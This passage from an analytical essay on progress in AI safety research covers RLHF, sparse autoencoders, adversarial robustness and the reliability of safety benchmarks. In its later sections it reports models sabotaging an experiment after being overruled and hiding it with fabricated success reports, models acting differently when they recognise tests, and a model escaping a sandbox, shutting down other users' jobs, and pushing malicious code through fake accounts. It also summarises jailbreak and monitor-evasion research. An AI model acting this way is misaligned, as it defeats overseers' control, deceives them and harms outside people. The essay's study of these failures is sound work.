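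This produces both bursts and stalls. Half of all waits last a single attempt, but one in a hundred lasts at least a hundred attempts, and one in a thousand lasts at least a thousand. As the search goes on, these rare long waits raise the average wait, which grows roughly as ln n, where n is the number of attempts so far. The search therefore produces about n/ln n records in n attempts.

| Attempts | Independent draws | Refinements, n/ln n | An even chance every time |
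|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 22 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 145 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,086 | 5,000 |

The figures for refinements show how the number of records grows and are not exact predictions. Yin and Wang's formula multiplies n/ln n by the share of attempts that are refinements and adds a small term for resets. If only a tenth of attempts are refinements, it gives about 21 records in 1,000 attempts instead of 145. But in the long run the number of records still grows in proportion to n/ln n, and most records still come from refinements.

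The model also gives a formula for the next wait. After n attempts, of which the last Q set no record, the chance that another w attempts set none either is about

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q).

The first factor is the chance that no reset succeeds, and the second is the chance that no refinement does. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of a record within the next 100 is 92% if the current stall has lasted 10 attempts, 55% if it has lasted 100, and 24% if it has lasted 500. When the stall is short compared with the whole history, the second factor matters most. The remaining wait then has about an even chance of being longer than the stall so far, as in Turchi's joke, but measured in attempts instead of years.

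The main predictions of Yin and Wang's model hold for any share of refinements above zero, including 100%. Because the model has an endless supply of parts to improve, a field that never attempted a reset would show the same bursts, stalls and growth, even though Yin and Wang credit the interplay between resets and refinements. So even if resets correspond to decisive insights and refinements to steady work, we can't tell from these patterns how much safety research needs new approaches, which is what Barak and Wentworth disagree about. Long stalls are normal in the model even when all progress is incremental, so a stall doesn't prove that a field needs a new paradigm.

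### Sharing the best solution

People can refine the best solution only if they can see it. The model therefore predicts that records accumulate faster when participants share their work, and Yin and Wang tested this using the MATLAB contests. In the earlier contests, everyone could see every solution from the start. In later contests, the organizers hid the solutions for the first two days and then revealed them. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length.

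Yin and Wang compared the closed first days of the later contests with the same days of the earlier, open ones, and also compared closed and open phases within the same contests. Participants set records faster after the solutions became visible, although records usually become rarer as a contest goes on. This is fairly good evidence that openness helped, but it comes from only 19 contests, and participants may have saved some ideas for the open phase. It also doesn't show that the solutions became 2.3 times better, since people who can copy the leader can set a record with a tiny change.

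The leader has an advantage when solutions are hidden. In closed data science contests, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is a tenfold fall between the hundredth attempt and the thousandth. The model predicts a fall of only about a third for the record holder, who alone can refine the best solution. Skill probably also explains some of the gap, because record holders tend to be good at the task.

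Yin and Wang expect the same pattern among companies that build advanced AI, with faster progress where developers release their models and a growing advantage for leaders where developers keep them private. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps its best safety monitor or training method secret makes it harder for outsiders to improve on it, because they have to beat a method they can't see or work on a worse one.

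### From attempts to years

Yin and Wang measure waits in attempts, but planners need them in years. A stall of 1,000 attempts lasts ten years at 100 attempts a year, but one day if AI agents make 1,000 attempts a day. Successive stalls can take more attempts and still end sooner if the number of attempts per year grows fast enough.

They also don't account for the size of each record. The superconductor that raised the record by 58 degrees in 1987 counts once, as would one that raised it by half a degree. A safety method that blocks one more kind of attack in a thousand would count as much as one that blocks nearly all of them. Many records in a short time can therefore add up to very little progress.

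Every task in the study has a clear score, so researchers can tell immediately whether an attempt has set a record. The rate of blackmail in a fixed test also provides a clear score, but the "fuzzy" tasks on which Leike's colleagues got stuck don't have one. Without a reliable score, researchers will sometimes replace a good part with a worse one and believe they have set a record.

In the model, nobody builds on a reset, or new approach, unless it beats the best existing solution on the first try. By that standard, planes would have been failures for 16 years, until they beat ocean liners across the Atlantic. If the missing insight in safety also starts out worse than the methods it will replace, someone who tracks only the best results so far will see no progress for years after the insight arrives.

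## What the record of safety research looks like so far

Safety research is young, but some of its methods have been around long enough to trace their progress. Learning from human feedback began to work on hard tasks in 2017 and changed commercial products in 2022. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting a model's internal workings, looked like a breakthrough in 2023 but disappointed their users in 2025. Researchers have tried since 2013 to protect models against deliberately misleading inputs, but other researchers have broken most of the defenses.

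### From robot backflips to InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward. A video game's score can serve as one, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward for training the robot or game player.

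The reward model gives every clip a score. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Chess ratings predict the results of games in much the same way. Because the reward model can score everything the system does, people had to judge less than 1% of it. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

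Christiano and colleagues used the same basic idea as algorithms from 2012 and 2014, which had handled much simpler tasks. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks. OpenAI's researchers then applied it to language, with short texts and summaries in 2019 and 2020 and whole books in 2021.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked its attempts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. When the resulting model, InstructGPT, and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters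 to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two main stages of this training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT is probably the best candidate for a jump in the history of alignment, but the size of the jump depends on the measure. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion parameters with GPT-2 to 175 billion with GPT-3 in fifteen months. At that pace, a hundredfold gain in size equals little more than a year of progress, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The full-sized InstructGPT gained more than that, but nobody has expressed its gain in parameters.

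Contractors' preference for InstructGPT also fell, from 85% to 71%, when Ouyang and colleagues put a few examples of good answers into GPT-3's prompt. InstructGPT's gains were uneven. On tasks where the model should use only the information provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. It was no better without that instruction, and much worse when asked to be toxic. It showed no improvement on tests of bias.

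So the method improved step by step for five years, and most people outside the field saw only the last step. Later refinements included *Direct preference optimization* (2023), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, mentions a successor that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer instead of a comparison. Anthropic's constitutional AI lets a model do much of the judging, guided by written principles.

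By 2026 developers were also teaching models the reasons behind the rules, as in the work on blackmail. Another Anthropic project, *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), teaches a model the content of its rules before the rest of its alignment training, which changes what it learns from that training. These methods have mostly extended human feedback rather than replaced it. The overall progress of this line of work is less clear. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

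Ouyang and colleagues had pointed out a more basic limit. Improving existing systems showed them quickly what worked, but it didn't confront them with the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. Five years of refinement made human judgment easier to use but did much less to extend it to work that people can't assess.

### How sparse autoencoders lost their lead

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know which activations indicate that the model is, for example, planning to deceive someone. This is hard to tell from single neurons, the basic units of the network, because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model reacted both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons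 by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. It is called sparse because only a few features are active at once. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

In early work in 2023, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model for how well a person could explain them, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, while many of the features an autoencoder found in the model were easy to describe. In 2024 several laboratories built autoencoders for much larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling them up as one of its two main goals in a progress update that year.

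The same summer, Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's version usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Many readers had missed this because of how papers reported the damage.

For example, suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10 if researchers blank out one layer, and is 2.4 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, even though the rise from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right next word has fallen by a third.

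In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of how well detectors identify requests for help with something harmful, which is a task people care about. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). They then tried the detectors on other requests, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters.

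The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. This is about the simplest possible detector, and it performed almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's version of the activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding useful information.

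The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. This would have let a detector tell them apart without detecting harmfulness. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on that kind of task with simple methods.

The earlier excitement had rested mostly on other kinds of evidence. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that most studies had measured how faithfully an autoencoder reproduces activations, and that few had compared its usefulness with that of standard tools. A method can beat all earlier ones on measures of faithfulness and still do worse than a simple probe. Researchers also couldn't check whether an autoencoder had found the right features, because nobody knows which features a real model has. *Sanity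 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features in artificial data where the features were known.

One critic replied that the DeepMind experiment actually tested whether a detector generalizes better when it relies on a few understandable concepts. If it doesn't, the critic argued, that is a limit of interpretability in general, not of autoencoders in particular. This is a fair objection to treating one task as decisive. Smith and colleagues agreed that no single result should count for much, but they were more troubled by the pattern. They argued that if autoencoders were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find good examples of them beating simpler methods.

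The team moved most of its effort elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described a turn from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, called this a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". A year later Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break models down into parts it could fully understand, but it now gives more weight to work that could help within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

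Interpretability research kept advancing after progress on its best-known tool stalled. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general. By June, researchers had published three papers tracing the change to something like an evil character inside the model and showing how to reverse it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* concludes from such cases that researchers should try the "dumb obvious old-fashioned thing" before anything clever.

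New methods have also kept arriving. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. In 2026 the company also introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model is using partway through its calculations, and others soon improved it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, added what looks like an ordinary refinement in October. Their version, which works mostly by discarding noisy data, reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier ones did.

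In late 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find one of the original examples of superposition, argued in Goodfire's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread that example and that most neurons were understandable all along. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain about 1.7% of neurons. With better tools, a newer model, and a neuron's positive and negative responses counted separately, roughly 90% are now estimated to have one main job. Cammarata warns that this number depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

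*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another model, reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. In the same study, AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

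If Goodfire is right, the field spent several years building a tool for a problem that networks mostly don't have, and progress now means going back to where it started. But these results, like the early ones for autoencoders, mainly measure how well researchers can describe the parts of a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that a main purpose of the field was to anticipate bad behavior before anyone has seen it. A good description of how a neuron responds to ordinary text may not be enough for that. Researchers still need to test Goodfire's neurons against a strong, simple alternative, the kind of test that autoencoders failed.

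### A decade of broken defenses

In 2013 researchers found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mistake it for something else. Many others proposed defenses. One of the best known, defensive distillation, appeared in 2015 and cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to under 0.5%. The next year Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that succeeded against it every time.

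This kept happening. Carlini took part in each of the studies below.

| Year | Defenses tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Defensive distillation | The new attacks always succeeded |
| 2017 | Ten ways to detect altered images | All ten failed |
| 2018 | Nine defenses from one conference | Six failed completely and one partly |
| 2020 | Thirteen defenses | All thirteen failed |
| 2025 | Twelve defenses for language models | Attacks on most succeeded over 90% of the time |

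The 2018 study explains much of the pattern. An attacker usually calculates how a small change to each pixel would shift the network's answer, then changes the pixels that matter most. Seven of the nine defenses made this calculation fail without removing the underlying weakness, so they looked strong against existing attacks but failed once someone found another way to do the calculation. Most of the defenses tested in 2025 had likewise reported attack success rates near zero, but a published defense also has to withstand attacks invented later.

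The two defenses that held up in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network and train it on the results. That method has improved slowly. On a standard set of small pictures, with a fixed limit on how much an attacker may change each one, the best networks classified about 45% correctly under attack in 2017 and about 74% in 2024, a gain of roughly four points a year. People can do this task easily, and so can networks that aren't under attack.

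For language models, the main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype. Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public, and someone found one within a week.

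There is still evidence of progress in how long attacks take, though not in whether any attack works. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Experts took ten minutes to find one that covered biological weapons in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. Seven hours is about forty times as long and might deter a casual user, but it is unlikely to deter a state's weapons programme.

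In 2026 defenders began to automate the search for weaknesses. Anthropic set out to build an automated system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company expressed only "moderate confidence" of success and warned that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict, but it finished the system ahead of schedule. It later tested the system against bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

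Automation helps defenders find holes earlier, but that doesn't mean there are fewer holes, and attackers can automate too. Anthropic's researchers also kept finding other weak points. In April they studied how poisoned training data could give a classifier a flaw that ordinary testing would miss, and in May they published examples that exploit the blind spots of AI monitors. Over thirteen years, robustness research has made little progress toward a lasting defense, but it has made progress in making attacks harder, in at least one case quickly.

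### Where "10% to 20% done" comes from

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the field is 10–20% done. The roughly 10,000 person-years spent so far would be between one third and two thirds of the work if alignment is as hard as making steam engines safe, but only about 0.3% if it is as hard as rocketry up to the end of Apollo.

To choose between these, the essay compares the projects after about 10,000 person-years of work. Steam-engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when engineers understood the physics and were close to finished. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when a team in New Mexico had test-fired most of its captured German V-2s and a Moon landing seemed generations away. The essay's impression is that alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry was.

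The author then reviews recent progress, including researchers' ability to practice on models they have deliberately misaligned. The author still calls the final estimate of the field's progress a "gut feeling" and puts it at "about 10%, maybe 20% if you discount grunt-work". The 20% figure leaves out the routine checking and patching that AI might do under supervision. The author is most confident that the field isn't yet 40% done.

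If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, as it has so far, the total work done in five years would be about two and a half times what it is now. At that rate, 10% would become 25%, and 20% would become 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would quadruple, giving 40% or 80%.

A percentage like this makes sense when a job has a known size and each year of work removes part of it. A decorator who has painted two of ten similar rooms is 20% done and can say when the rest will be ready. Trying to remember a forgotten password has no such measurable stages. The author acknowledges that if alignment needs a new paradigm, much of the work so far may have been wasted. People have spent an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, less than on alignment, and adding more people wouldn't necessarily solve it sooner. Because the percentage assumes that progress is steady, it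 can't be evidence that it is.

Estimates of progress can fall even as person-years of effort accumulate. Anyone who judged robustness to be 20% solved after reading about defensive distillation in 2015 should have lowered that figure a year later. The years spent on sparse autoencoders count fully as effort, even if the main result was that simpler tools worked better.

The forecast also treats every year of work as equally productive, although the author expects the last part to be the slowest. The number is still useful because it implies that five years of growth at the present rate wouldn't finish the work, even under the assumption most favorable to steady progress.

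### What three histories can show

Human feedback, autoencoders and adversarial defenses are famous partly because something dramatic happened to them. Methods that improved quietly, or that nobody took up, are easier to forget. Three cases would also be too few even if they had been chosen at random. If one of the three had then produced a lasting jump, the true share of research lines that do so could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

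One case can still disprove a general claim. InstructGPT shows that a modest amount of safety work can sometimes do more for users than making a model a hundred times larger. Many capable people have worked on adversarial robustness for a decade without solving it, so sustained effort doesn't guarantee a solution. We can't predict from either case how work on the next problem will go, especially if it concerns systems that people can no longer check.

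A better record would start from a list of methods that were not chosen for their results. The 2018 study of defenses came close. It tested nearly all the defenses of a certain kind from one conference and found that seven of nine failed at least partly. Researchers could do the same for the rest of the field by taking every safety method published in, say, 2023 and comparing each one with the simplest alternative on current models.

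## Whether safety scores measure the progress that matters

Comparisons of safety methods on current models, and the falling violation rates that support the steady view, are useful only if the tests measure safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for both capability and alignment, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the difference. A capability test shows what a model can do, such as solve a difficult equation. An alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. Good behavior in the test doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the model may have detected the test or never met a situation that would lead it to misbehave.

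### Scores that rise with capability

A safety score can improve simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this might be happening. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, from school mathematics to medical exam questions. They put the tests on a common scale, then combined each model's 12 scores into a weighted sum, choosing the weights that made the sums vary most between models. This sum was the model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation across all the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used a Spearman correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are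 unrelated and −100% if they are reversed.

| Test of how well models satisfy people | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment tests behaved much like two more capability tests. Ren and colleagues count correlations under 40% as low. Some models without chat training beat many with it on MT-Bench, which uses AI models to grade answers to 80 questions.

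Because the Chatbot Arena result is based on only 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 82%. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and capability explains more of the differences in such a mixed group than it would among the leading models of one year.

A safety gain can be real even when the score correlates highly with capability. More capable systems may well cause fewer accidents, and Barak expects alignment to rise with capability. But if capability drives a score, its trend mostly reflects how fast capabilities are growing, and extra safety research wouldn't speed it up. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would track capability, so they recommended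 reporting the correlation for each new one.

Newer tests are better at separating safety from capability. In the audit of Claude's constitution, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each broke the rules roughly three times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. All three are highly capable, so capability alone can't explain the gap. It could still explain part of the improvement from one Claude model to the next, because the models became more capable while their training changed.

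The cleanest way to separate safety gains from capability gains is to change only the safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving the models' general ability, so the safety gain can't have come from greater capability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, though automated results haven't always transferred this well.

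### Failures that a test misses

The constitution audit used a tool called Petri. When the team applied a different search method, SURF, to the constitution's most important rules, they mostly found Claude models inventing data, citations and steps in mathematical arguments. These fabrications made up 72% of the violations that SURF found in Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest violation rate in the main audit. Anthropic's own report on Sonnet 4.6 had described the model as improving on hallucinations.

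Petri also found failures that simpler tests missed. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in Anthropic's tests, but it wrote about 600 lines of working attack code during a longer conversation with Petri.

The 72% is a share of the violations found, and it doesn't measure how often users encounter fabricated claims. SURF is especially good at finding the most easily reproduced violations, so its results aren't a random sample of ordinary use. They do show that the audit's 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 is the rate at which one method found violations, and that the full rate could be higher.

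Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered in a model. Suppose two searches find 20 and 15 kinds of failure. If 12 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25, and the searches have found nearly all of them. If only 3 appear in both, the estimate is 100, and about two thirds remain undiscovered. It is a little worrying, then, that one search, Petri, had not picked out the main finding of another, SURF, as a major problem. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, so it will be too low if both rely on similar AI models that miss the same failures.

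Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures a year after the original blackmail tests, on which Anthropic's models had improved a lot. They wrote new workplace scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory objects to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and its manager overrules it. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the manager asked directly.

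None of the Claude models hid its interference, but several interfered openly without permission. Opus 4.5 did so in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Opus 4.6 had a lower violation rate than Opus 4.5 in the constitution audit, but it did no better here and perhaps worse. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance, but the other differences between successive models could be. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a model's rate may be low only because they didn't find a version of the scenario in which it would misbehave.

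Forecasters can compare safety scores across years if the test stays fixed, but developers learn what it contains and may train on similar cases, as Anthropic did with blackmail. A new test reveals new failures but has no past scores for comparison. Running it on old models too would supply those scores, provided that developers keep the old models available.

A fixed test becomes more misleading the less training carries over to situations outside it. If Lindsey is right that alignment training often generalizes poorly, scores on familiar tests will improve faster than behavior elsewhere. The results of Chen and colleagues are evidence against that view, although they concern failures that researchers had already described and could measure. Lindsey's remark is a general judgment from inside Anthropic and doesn't include a number, so we can't use it to decide how much to discount any particular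 score.

### Models that recognize tests

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and risks, with most new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The researchers examined the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, they found evidence that the model was privately considering the possibility that it was being tested.

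Anthropic considers that low enough for its tests to give a reasonably complete picture. A simple calculation partly supports this. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and suspected tests equally often however tempting the scenario, its true rate of misconduct would be about 1.4 times the measured one. That error is too small to explain a fall from 15% to 2%. The error would be larger if the model suspected tests most often in the scenarios where it might otherwise misbehave.

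Test recognition can distort a trend more than a single score, because the share of tests a model recognizes can change from one model to the next. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of its tests, and misbehaves at rate *v* in those and at rate *u* in the others. The measured rate of misbehavior is (1 − *a*)*u* + *av*, while the rate in real use is closer to *u*. The table shows three imaginary generations of a model that never misbehaves when it recognizes a test (*v* = 0).

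| Generation | Tests recognized | Misconduct in other tests | Measured misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 2% |

The measured rate falls by three quarters, and the model's conduct in real use hasn't changed at all.

The bias can also go the other way and make real progress look like decline, because a model may misbehave more readily when it treats everyone in the scenario as fictional. If a model misbehaves in 20% of the scenarios it identifies as tests, and the share it identifies rises from 20% to 80% while misconduct in the rest falls from 10% to 5%, the measured rate of misconduct rises from 12% to 17%.

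There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. In 12 of its 20 runs of the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that means almost nothing with so few runs.

Researchers have some ways to reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test environment that models could not reliably tell from real use. Anthropic also audited a version of Mythos Preview with its internal signs of test recognition suppressed before letting staff use the model widely. If misconduct rises when researchers suppress these signs, the ordinary score overstated the model's safety.

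Counting how often models mention a test in writing is likely to become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer written mentions could then mean only that models were writing out less of their reasoning. Anthropic's internal method avoids this problem, but the company hadn't applied it to any model before Mythos Preview, so it had no earlier figure to compare with the 29%.

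### Rarer failures with worse consequences

Even an accurate violation rate can fall while the danger grows. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure it had, but also as probably the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. In the system card, Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder routes. Misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, and deceptive behavior also fell by more than half. But users gave the new model harder tasks and more access, and they watched it less closely.

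Most of the problems came from early versions. When a simulated user told one to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge, it did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another, told to stop one test job, shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also hid rule-breaking, though in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version, which still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

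The expected harm from a model is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks and the harm per failure. If the failure rate halves, but people give the model three times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much harm, the expected harm triples even though a chart of the failure rate would show progress.

The constitution audit recorded how many violations there were and how serious the worst one was. Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the violation rate fell by about four fifths, while the severity of the worst violation fell only from 10 to 9 out of 10. Sonnet 4.6 did better, with a worst score of 6. But each worst score comes from a single conversation, and a search this small can easily miss something worse.

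An audit that finds no violations in 200 conversations is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks. Companies can instead search their records of real use and training, but these searches can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining access to other organizations' computers but missed a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

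The most serious incident of this kind came to light at AISI in July 2026. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, a later model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which AISI allowed in such tests at the time, and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

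Other models did much less of this. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's figures. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought everything was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that testers should treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

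Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. A lower attack rate alone can't show which explanation is right, as the three imaginary generations illustrate.

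Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defends existing tests by pointing out that earlier system cards had already described motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, the two alignment problems behind that summer's incidents. Testing had therefore revealed the right kinds of failure, but not how much damage they could do when a stronger model had internet access. The behavior appeared in about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs in that setting. An average across many ordinary situations can hide a very high rate in one dangerous situation.

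### What a score needs before its trend can be extended

Forecasters have had similar trouble with capability scores, which are easier to interpret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared scores on the old and new versions of METR's time horizon test. Among seven models with results on both, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series without adjusting would see progress speed up when only the test had changed. Costa estimates that detecting a distortion half that size would take about 31 models.

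Safety scores need the same kind of link between versions, including when the auditor or judge changes. The constitution audit used Opus 4.5 as its auditor for Claude's rules but Sonnet 4.5 for OpenAI's, so the two violation rates aren't on the same scale. Keeping the same auditor forever doesn't work either, because a newer model may avoid more traps simply because it is more capable than the auditor. Opus 4.5, for example, audited the newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When researchers bring in a stronger auditor, they need to test the older models with it too.

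The measure should also include scenarios that developers have never trained on, written by teams that search in different ways. Researchers should use the same method to estimate when each model recognizes that it is being tested, and report misconduct in those tests separately. Because harm depends on more than how often a model fails, they should count failures at each level of severity and multiply those counts by how much people use the model for the kind of work being tested. To credit safety research with an improvement, they have to compare models of similar capability, or the same model before and after a change in its safety training.

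Costa found that 52 of 71 quantitative results in a record of AI progress came from a single METR programme. Results from one programme can share the same error, so a smooth line through them is weaker evidence than one through independent results. The same caution applies when one company writes the rules, trains the model and supplies the auditor.

A safety score should have a history of predicting what happens in real use. Researchers can check this by comparing models' pre-release scores with the incidents that users and monitors later recorded. Mythos Preview is one discouraging case. Anthropic's audits during training gave no clear sense of how severe its failures could be, and a 24-hour review before wider internal use also missed the worst behavior. Staff then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions that had scored better than Opus 4.6.

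## Whether more researchers, human or AI, make progress steadier

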